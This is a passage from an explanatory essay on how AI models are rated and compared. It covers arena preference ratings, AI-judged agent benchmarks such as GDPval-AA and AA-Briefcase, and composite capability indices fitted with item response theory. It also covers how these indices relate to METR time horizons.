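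The more important disagreement is over how much a company can gain. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. These figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, and LMArena complained that the researchers had chosen that spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A simple calculation for identical models gives a similar answer. After 3,000 votes a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the highest of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high on average. Votes cast after the release gradually remove this error.

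Real differences between variants don't disappear in this way. LMArena considers this a benefit, because testing helps companies find the version people like best. However, a company with 27 attempts will tend to outrank an equally capable one with one attempt. The version people like best may also differ from the one they can use. LMArena wrote in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly released model.

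Companies whose models appear often also receive more of the visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of 500 prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the same gain may not appear on the public leaderboard.

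The operators also said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. The April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants in private. If a developer later releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for scores that were high by chance, but companies that test more variants still have more to choose from and see more user requests.

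### GDPval-AA: rating agents' documents and spreadsheets

Artificial Analysis applies the same mathematics to agents' work in GDPval-AA. Each agent attempts 220 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments from 44 occupations. One task is to draw a stage plot for a touring band, a one-page PDF that shows every microphone, amplifier and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. For each task, the agent works in a harness called Stirrup, with a command line, web search and up to 250 turns, and then submits its files.

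According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AI models do all the judging. The software removes the names from two agents' submissions, puts them in random order and passes them to one of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. The judge also receives the assignment and its reference files, and picks a winner or declares a tie. Using judges from three companies limits the effect of any bias a judge has toward models from its own company. But Gemini judges all the tasks that involve audio or video, so those tasks lack this protection.

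At first, each agent meets a wide range of opponents. Later matches mostly pair agents with similar ratings, because these matches are more informative. A match in which one side has a 91% chance of winning provides a third as much statistical information as a match between equals.

The first version used a single judge, but the judges and the scale have since changed, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*.

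| | First version | Version 2 (June 2026) | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 3 Pro | Rotating panel of AI models | Rotating panel of AI models |
| Turn limit | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Reference point | Not human work | Human performance at 1000 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1600 |

Ratings from different versions of a benchmark can't be compared directly, though the gaps between agents can stay similar. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769 on the first scale, and at 1638 and 1531 on the second. Both ratings are about 250 points lower on the second scale, but Opus 4.8's lead shrank only from 121 points to 107, which lowers its expected win rate against GPT-5.5 from 67% to 65%.

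When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 2, Claude Fable 5 led with a rating of 1818, which was 818 points above human performance. Taken literally, this gap means that judges would prefer its work to a human professional's 99% of the time. There is good reason to doubt so precise a figure, because AI models made the comparisons. Most matches also pair agents with similar ratings, so the 818 points are largely a sum of smaller gaps between agents, each with its own error. Version 2.1 compares agents only with one another, so human work no longer sets the scale.

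Version 2.1 also makes allowance for unreliable judges, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model called Crowd-BT. In the usual form of that model, a judge follows the Bradley–Terry odds with probability η and reverses them otherwise. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins, then

$$P(\text{judge prefers } A) = \eta\,p + (1-\eta)(1-p)$$

An agent that wins 75% of its matches against a rival has a lead of 191 points in the ordinary model. If η is 0.9, the same results imply a p of 81% and a lead of 255 points. Artificial Analysis found that the change largely preserved the order of the agents. But with η at 0.9, a 100-point lead on the new scale means that judges prefer the higher-rated agent 61% of the time, compared with 64% in the ordinary model.

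### AA-Briefcase: ratings combined with fixed criteria

AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis benchmark, has 91 tasks from four simulated projects that last several weeks. An agent has to find what it needs among thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. AI judges check its work against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, and separately compare the quality of its analysis and presentation with another agent's. To combine the three scores, Artificial Analysis converts the pass-or-fail results into simulated matches and fits ratings to those matches as well. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1000.

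Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating when the benchmark appeared in June 2026. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that the model met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks, and that no agent scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks. The ratings alone would show that Fable 5 was ahead of its rivals, but not that almost all of its submissions missed at least one criterion.

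### Do ratings have a ceiling?

Ratings have no upper limit, but the tasks and the judges limit how far one agent can pull ahead of another. Suppose two agents do equally good work on 80% of the tasks, where judges split their votes evenly, and the stronger agent wins every comparison on the rest. It then wins 60% of all comparisons, for a lead of 70 points. If both agents improve until only 5% of the tasks reveal a difference, the lead shrinks to 17 points, even if the stronger agent still wins every comparison on those tasks. A set of tasks can therefore saturate while the ratings keep rising, and the sign of saturation is that the best agents have similar ratings.

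This may be happening on GDPval-AA. In November 2026, the top three agents in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* were within 10 points of one another, much less than the margins of error. The same three were clearly apart in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*:

| Agent | GDPval-AA v2.1 | AA-Briefcase v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1866 ± 26 | 1800 ± 12 |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 1857 ± 25 | 1729 ± 10 |
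| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 ± 27 | 1675 ± 11 |

The agents may differ more in the skills that AA-Briefcase requires, or the GDPval tasks may have become too easy to separate the leaders. GDPval-AA made up 20% of Artificial Analysis's overall index in June 2026. Artificial Analysis had cut that share to 10% by September and later removed the benchmark from the index.

Judges' mistakes also compress the scale. If a judge picks the worse submission in one comparison out of ten, however large the difference, no agent can win more than 90% of its matches, and the largest lead that direct comparisons can show is 382 points. Crowd-BT can undo this if its estimate of η is right. But using a single η for all comparisons treats a judge as equally reliable on every pair, and judges probably become less reliable as the work improves. Finding the one mistake in an excellent financial model may take as much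 skill as building it. Claude Opus 5, one of the GDPval-AA judges, is rated 1730 at its highest effort setting and has to judge work by agents rated up to 136 points higher. Layout or length may decide the vote when a judge can't find a difference in substance.

Ratings can also change when the pool of agents changes. Claude Fable 5's rating on version 2 of GDPval-AA fell from 1818 at launch to about 1756 in July as other agents joined, according to systems-analysis.ru. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, new agents would change the gaps between existing ones only by chance. But the model assumes that preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C.

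Preferences can instead run in a circle, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 70% of votes. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the three models get the same rating, so each is predicted to win 50% of its votes against the others. If a company then enters a copy of B that gets the same results as B against A and C and splits votes evenly with B, A does well against both copies, and its rating rises to 35 points above B's and 70 above C's. C is now in last place, even though no model has changed and C still beats A in 70% of votes.

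Removing models can also distort a ranking, especially if it breaks the chains of comparisons that connect the remaining models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models they studied had almost stopped appearing in new matches, although the operators had officially retired only 47. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

Even a reliable gain in rating doesn't show which tasks an agent has become able to do. An agent may gain 100 points because it can now complete analyses it used to fail, or because its slides look better. On AA-Briefcase, the agents that most often looked at images of their own documents before submitting them had the best presentation ratings. Fable 5 did so 21 times per task on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about once every ten tasks. An agent that started doing this more often could gain points without getting better at the analysis.

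## Composite indices fitted with item response theory

The agents that tied on GDPval-AA got clearly different scores on AA-Briefcase, so whether two agents look equal can depend on the benchmark. A *composite index* reduces this problem by combining each model's results on several benchmarks into one score.

### A weighted average of nine benchmarks

The simplest composite is a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index covers nine benchmarks in four categories, and Artificial Analysis gives each category 25% of the total:

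| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long simulated office projects | 15% |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command line | 10% |
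| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific tasks in a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge, and not inventing answers | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% |

The nine scores are calculated differently. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit but awards zero for a task if the agent breaks one of its rules, while GDP.pdf gives credit only for answers that meet every criterion. AA-Briefcase produces a rating, which Artificial Analysis turns into a fraction by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,800 becomes 0.65 and adds 9.75 points to the index, and another 100 rating points would add 0.75. The company freezes this rating when it adds a model to the index, so later changes to the published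 rating don't affect the model's total.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the category scores of one model, Mistral Large 4: 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. Their average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. Weighting Knowledge Work at 40% and the other categories at 20% each would raise the model's score to 29.0.

The right weights depend on the index's purpose. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for professions such as law and finance, with weights based on how often each capability appears in that profession's tasks. AA-Briefcase makes up 30% of the Finance & Accounting Index, twice its share of the main index.

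A new version of the index can change every model's score. Version 4.0 cut the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported, because leading models had mastered many of the old tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June, Claude Fable 5 led with 60. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5 at 63 on version 4.1.1. In September, Artificial Analysis released version 4.3, which used a new edition of Terminal-Bench and added AutomationBench-AA. Opus 5's score fell to 51 and Fable 5's to 50, though neither model had become weaker.

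The publisher makes such changes because a benchmark that the leading models have saturated no longer helps a weighted average separate them. If they all score 95% on a benchmark with a 10% weight, it adds 9.5 points to each total. Replacing it with a harder test on which they score 35% lowers each total by six points. An average also requires a score on every component for every model, so someone would have to run a 2023 model on all nine current benchmarks to place it on the index, and it would probably score near zero on most of them.

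### What item response theory adds

Item response theory can compare models that took different tests, because it estimates the difficulty of the tests as well as the ability of the models. Ho and colleagues, whose method Epoch AI uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

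Here σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When C and D are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α determines how fast the score rises with capability. A model whose capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1, and 95% if the slope is 3.

Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions, because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two separately scored halves would double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

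The method can link models that have no test in common. For example, suppose model P was tested only on an old benchmark, X, model R only on a new one, Y, and model Q on both. Suppose also that X has a difficulty of 0 and that both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | – | 73% | 4 |

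Q scored 88% on X, so its capability is two units above X's difficulty, at 2. Q scored 27% on Y, so Y's difficulty is one unit above Q's capability, at 3. R scored 73% on Y, so its capability is one unit above Y's difficulty, at 4. The method predicts that R would score 98% on X and that P would score 5% on Y.

An error in Q's results affects the estimate for R. If a better harness had raised Q's score on X from 88% to 92%, the estimates would be 2.4 for Q and 4.4 for R, even though R's result would not have changed.

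The example also assumed that Y's slope was known. If the slope were 0.5 instead of 1, Q's 27% would put Y's difficulty at 4, and R's capability would be 6. A second model that took both tests could reveal the slope. If it scored 73% on X, its expected score on Y would be 12% with a slope of 1 and 18% with a slope of 0.5. A difference of six percentage points on one test would therefore change the estimated gap between P and R from four units to six. Reliable estimates need many models that took overlapping sets of tests.

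### How the fit works

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch had run some of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and took the other results from outside sources. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models link few benchmarks. If a model had results under several settings, they used the highest.

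The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts all of them together to make this sum as small as possible, where s is the actual score:

$$\sum_{m,b}\Big(s_{mb} - \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)\Big)^2 + \text{penalty}$$

The penalty, a form of *regularization*, grows with the squares of the estimated values, which discourages extreme ones. Without it, a benchmark on which every model scores zero could have an infinite estimated difficulty. The calculation takes a few seconds.

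The fit also determines how much each benchmark affects each model's estimated capability. A score is most informative where the curve is steep. If two benchmarks have the same slope parameter, one on which a model scores 50% gets about 160 times as much weight in that model's estimate as one on which it scores 98%. A saturated benchmark therefore has almost no effect on the ranking of the leading models and does not need to be removed. It still helps to place the weaker models that connect older tests to newer ones.

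As with Elo ratings, the predictions depend only on differences, here between capability and difficulty, so the scores alone don't determine where zero lies on the scale. They don't determine the unit either, because halving every capability and difficulty and doubling every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Using another benchmark instead changed the estimates only slightly.

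That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each. The model still fits the data quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions explain an average of 81% of the variation between AI models. But a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores equally well, so the data don't show that the logistic curve is the right shape.

### From capability units to ECI points

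For the published ECI, Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated for these models were 1.81 and 2.65, so on their data the conversion is:

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - 1.81}{2.65 - 1.81} \approx 130 + 23.8\,(C - 1.81)$$

| Model | Capability | ECI from this formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 |
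| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 139.8 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 141.2 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.7 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150 |

Epoch keeps adding results and refitting the model, so the live scores differ somewhat from the formula's values. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses an ECI of 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about two points above the formula's value, and 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. In September 2026, Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* listed that model at 167.

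An ECI point does not correspond to a fixed change in task performance. A gain of 20 points, or 0.84 capability units, would raise a score of 50% to 70% on a benchmark with a slope as gentle as WinoGrande's, but to 97% on one four times as steep. The scale's origin is also arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that a model with a score of 150 is 15% more capable than one with 130.

Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a yardstick, since many people have used both. That gap is about 25 points, so Astra's lead over GPT-5 is roughly two-thirds as large. They admit that people's sense of such a gap is vague and may partly reflect a model's speed or price. They also suggest converting capability into a time horizon.

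Small differences in the index are not very reliable. When the paper came out in late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 capability units of one another, or five ECI points. The error bars show how far one estimate can move before the loss (the quantity the fit minimizes) rises by 5%, so they are not confidence intervals.

A common scale is most useful for comparing models that have few tests in common. Gringras and Salahshoor used the ECI to check how up to date academic studies of AI are. Across 12,668 papers, the median study tested models 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For many papers, they had to estimate the testing date. The median gap was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date, so the estimated dates may explain part of the larger figure.

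### The FrontierCS Capabilities Index

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model to a complete set of results from one benchmark, whereas the ECI relies on incomplete results from many sources. Their benchmark has 48 tasks, nearly all based on published computer science research. For each of the research-based tasks, they deleted a paper's main contribution from its released code and asked agents to write a replacement that beat the original. Thirteen agents attempted every task once, for a total of 624 runs.

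A run passes only if it beats the human code on every metric, such as speed or accuracy, in every hidden test. Counting only passes would discard a lot of information. For instance, no run passed a task to speed up AI video generation, but GPT-6 Astra's code was faster than the original on every clip and missed the image-quality limits on only two. The FrontierCS Capabilities Index (FCI) therefore uses both the metrics on which each run beat the human code and the margin between the run's overall score and the human code's.

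For each metric, the chance that an agent beats the human code is:

$$P = \sigma(\theta + u - \beta)$$

Here θ is the agent's strength, β is the metric's difficulty, and u is the *run effect*, which is how much better or worse the run went than is usual for that agent. All the metrics in a run share one u. Without the run effect, the fit would treat one lucky run that beat five metrics as five independent signs of strength. For a similar reason, metrics that every run beats or misses together count as one.

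The run effect was large, with a standard deviation of about two logits. An agent with an even chance of beating a metric in a typical run has an 89% chance in a run one standard deviation better than typical and an 11% chance in a run one standard deviation worse.

The index sets a weaker agent, Kimi K2.7, at 0 and counts ten points per logit:

$$\text{FCI} = 10\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{Kimi K2.7}})$$

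An agent with a ten-point lead has 2.72 times the odds of beating any given metric, if both agents' runs go equally well.

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest FCI, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The pass rates give almost the same order. Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, and every other agent passed fewer than half. The index mainly adds a difficulty for each task, defined as the FCI at which an agent would have an even chance of passing. The median task's difficulty is about equal to Opus 5.5's FCI, so the benchmark can still measure stronger agents. However, the 90% intervals are so wide that they separate only agents that are far apart on the scale.

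The ranking also depends on how much each run is allowed to cost. When Mang and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it hadn't finished within a given budget, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets and Opus 5.5 at the largest. DeepSeek's lead is less certain because it depends on how the researchers priced its tokens.

### Zhu's scale and its precision at the frontier

Zhu needed a capability scale in order to compare AI prices at constant quality, and fitted one to 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The formula contains the same three quantities as the ECI's, with θ for capability:

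$$\text{logit}(s) = a\,(\theta - d) + \text{error}$$

Zhu's method measures error in logits, while the ECI method uses percentage points, and this matters near 0% and 100%. Suppose one model scores 50% where the curve predicts 52%, and another scores 1% where the curve predicts 3%. The ECI method counts the two errors equally. In logits, the second error is 14 times as large, and because the fit uses squared errors, it counts about 200 times as much. Zhu's scale is therefore more sensitive at the extremes, both to real differences and to differences caused by a few faulty questions.

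The first stage of the fit uses only ten *anchor* benchmarks, each with at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after. The second stage keeps their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. This prevents new benchmarks with few results from distorting the link between old and new models, but any fault in the anchors affects the whole scale. The six benchmarks with signs of leaked answers are all anchors.

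The estimates were most precise for the strongest models. Zhu had expected the opposite, because those models saturate many benchmarks. The median standard error fell from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth, mainly because developers and leaderboard operators run leading models on more benchmarks. Reducing a standard error that much by adding similar tests would take about five times as many tests.

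A composite index can therefore remain precise at the frontier even when several of its benchmarks have saturated, as long as people keep testing the leading models on new ones. But a standard error measures only the effect of chance, assuming that the statistical model behind the scale is correct, and does not include the effect of leaked answers.

Scales built in different ways rank models in largely the same order. Zhu's scale has a correlation of 0.930 with the ECI across 504 models, and a rank correlation of 0.70 with LMArena's human preference ranking across 69. Zhu's paper calls this agreement weak support, since almost any competent measure would pass such a test, and the ECI draws on many of the same scores.

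### One number for several skills

All three scales assume that ability has one dimension, so a model with a higher score should do better on every kind of test. The *residuals*, the differences between actual and predicted scores, show where this assumption fails. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. But on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

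The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic has concentrated on coding and Google on images. They also cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who analyzed nearly the same data and found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is general capability. The second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", is a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

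When models have different strengths, their ranking depends on the mix of tests. Suppose model A scores 73% on coding tests and 50% on vision tests, while model B scores 50% on coding and 73% on vision. If all the tests have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the two models get the same capability score on an index with equal numbers of coding and vision tests. With three coding tests for every vision test, A gets 0.72 and B gets 0.23. A company that wants a coding agent would learn more from the coding scores than from either index.

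Zhu tried to test the one-dimension assumption but could not settle it, because too few models have results on the same sets of benchmarks. Results on individual questions gave mixed evidence. Zhu fitted a separate scale to each of five benchmarks with question-level records and compared each scale with the overall one. The median rank correlation was 0.728, but the correlation for a set of chess puzzles was only 0.098, so an agent's overall score would be almost no help in predicting how well it solves chess puzzles.

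### Gaps in the data and unlike tests

Any fitted index is less reliable for new benchmarks, because at first few models have been tested on them and most score close to zero, on the flat part of the curve. If a benchmark has a slope of 1, a model that scores 2% is 3.9 units below its difficulty, and one that scores 1% is 4.6 units below. That one-point difference in score shifts the estimated difficulty by 0.7 units, nearly the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimates should improve as stronger models reach the steeper part of the curve. Until then, estimates at the top of the scale are the most likely to change.

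Scores from different harnesses are another source of error. Ho and colleagues left out the many special harnesses that developers built for SWE-bench Verified, but most of their outside sources did not test every model in the same harness. GPT-6 Astra's best scores in the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, for example, are 6.4 logits apart. An index that follows the ECI paper's rule and uses the higher score would compare Astra in its best harness with other models in whichever harness the source used.

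Mang and colleagues avoided mixing harnesses for the same model, but they ran most models in their developer's own harness, such as Claude Code for Opus 5.5 and Codex CLI for Astra. The FCI therefore rates pairs of models and harnesses. This helps someone choosing a product, but it can't show how much of a lead comes from the model rather than the harness.

The choice of benchmarks can also favor some models. Developers, who usually decide which results to publish, supplied 26% of the scores in Zhu's data and 40% of those on the ten anchors, which link the results on a common scale. Ho and colleagues suspect that their own set of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning and covers too little economically useful work.

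Ho and colleagues tested whether developers' attention inflates scores by comparing nine recent benchmarks that at least one big AI company had reported with ten that none had. The models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about three ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the gap may be due to chance. The test could also have missed a real effect, because it counted a benchmark as a target for every developer if any of eight companies had ever published a score on it.

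## Do capability indices and time horizons show the same progress?

Since 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about the same number of points each year, while the longest time horizon has doubled every few months. These linear and exponential trends may describe the same improvement on different scales. If so, researchers could use an index built from existing benchmark results to predict time horizons without the cost of timing people on hundreds of tasks.

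### Predicting a horizon from an index

Ho and colleagues compared the capabilities they had estimated with the time horizons that Kwa and colleagues had published. They chose about 60% of the shared models at random and fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon. They then used the line to predict the horizons of the other 40%. With C for capability and H for the 50% horizon in minutes, the line is:

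$$H = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The predictions explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Ho and colleagues then repeated the analysis using one benchmark at a time. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave an R² of 0.75. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared at least five models with METR's data, and the median R² for those 18 was 0.62.

Six of the 18 benchmarks beat the index, and FrontierMath reached an R² of 0.97, but none of the six had more than 13 models in common with METR's data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. That is odd for a coding benchmark and shows how erratic such small comparisons can be.

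The index had about twice as many models, roughly 26, which leaves about ten for the test. If R² is treated as a squared correlation, ten models give a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.96, so the index's lead over GPQA Diamond could be due to chance. Time also inflates all of these figures, because newer models tend to do better on every measure. Two measures can therefore correlate strongly even if neither helps explain why two models released in the same month have different horizons.

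For individual models, the formula can be wrong by a factor of two:

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate, original suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
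| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same capability score, but Sonnet's time horizon is twice as long. This may be because Claude models are strong at coding, which helps on METR's tasks.

### From index points to doublings

In the formula, equal steps in capability multiply the horizon by equal factors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 capability units, or 20 ECI points, apart. Over that distance, the predicted horizon grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.84), or about 22, which is 4.5 doublings. The predicted horizon therefore doubles about every 4.5 ECI points.

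| ECI | Capability | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1.81 | 8 minutes |
| 140 | 2.23 | 38 minutes |
| 150 | 2.65 | 3 hours |
| 160 | 3.07 | 14 hours |
| 167 | 3.36 | 42 hours |

Each ten-point increase in the index multiplies the horizon by 4.7, so if the index rises in a straight line over time, the horizon rises exponentially. The two charts look different because of the choice of axis, and METR's chart also becomes a straight line when its vertical axis is logarithmic.

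Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts recent growth at about 15 ECI points a year. That is equivalent to 3.4 doublings of the time horizon a year, or one every 3.6 months. METR's fits gave doubling times of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and, in January 2026, 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) also reported a recent doubling time of three to four months.

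This agreement can't independently confirm METR's trend, because Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to estimate how much the horizon grows per unit of capability. Multiplying that estimate by the number of units gained per year largely gives back the growth rate of METR's horizons. The calculation does show that the two trends are consistent with one conversion rate.

The conversion rate between ECI points and doublings of the time horizon is uncertain. From the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, METR's measured horizon grew only about sevenfold on the original suite, which works out to 7 ECI points per doubling. From the same Sonnet model to Claude Opus 4.5, which has an ECI of 149.9, the rate is 5.1 points per doubling on the original suite and 4.1 on the enlarged one.

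Ho and colleagues also give two different doubling times for time horizons. They found that the best models gained 0.55 capability units a year, which they translate in the main text into a doubling time of around 5 months. In a footnote, they calculate that horizons would grow by a factor of 7.6 a year, which means doubling about every 4 months. The formula gives the footnote's figure. A doubling time of 5 months would fit a growth rate of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of their 95% interval.

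Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon changes by the same factor, the 4.58 in Ho and colleagues' formula changes but the 3.69 does not, so the formula is more reliable for converting growth rates than for assigning a number of hours to a model. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

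Ho and colleagues also project a capability of 4.4 for October 2028, which they translate into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. But their formula gives about 1,900 hours for that capability, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. METR counts working time, so on its scale the projection is nearly a working year.

GPT-6 Astra's 42 hours in the table is also an extrapolation, far above the horizons used to derive the formula and well past METR's 16-hour limit for reliable estimates. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from the ECI far exceed what companies' own data show. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's newer task suite and an index called MCI.

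### A forecast for two new models

New models provide a better test, because the forecaster doesn't know the answer. In February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict the horizons of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex before METR published them. In a poll, the forecaster's social media followers predicted an average of 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex.

The forecaster added four benchmarks to Epoch's data and refitted the capability scale on a total of ten. They then fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using eight models that METR had already measured. The predicted horizon was close to the poll's figure for Codex and far above it for Opus.

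Only one benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.0, had results for both models. Codex scored 65% on it and Opus 63%. Opus's estimate was high because it scored very well on ARC-AGI-2, which the fit treated as the hardest of the ten tests. The forecaster suspected that both companies had chosen to publish results that made their models look good, and ultimately guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

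Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding them gave Gemini an estimated time horizon of 11 hours. It also lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro, which moved Codex slightly ahead of Opus even though neither model's own scores had changed.

METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The first fit had correctly placed Opus well above the poll, and the forecaster's adjustment made the prediction worse. But METR's estimate is also fragile. Without failures on trivial tasks, it was 9 hours, close to the forecaster's guess. An index can evidently predict the rough size of a new model's horizon within weeks of its release, but it can't reliably rank two models that companies have tested on different benchmarks.

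### Faster progress since 2024

Both measures sped up at around the same time. Epoch found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. At 4.5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that is one doubling every 6.8 months, the same as the 207-day doubling time in METR's first paper. A single conversion rate therefore roughly fits both the slower and the faster period, although the two analyses don't cover exactly the same periods.

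Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests for acceleration more formally. Epoch fitted several types of curve, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the fourth measure did not. Epoch traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

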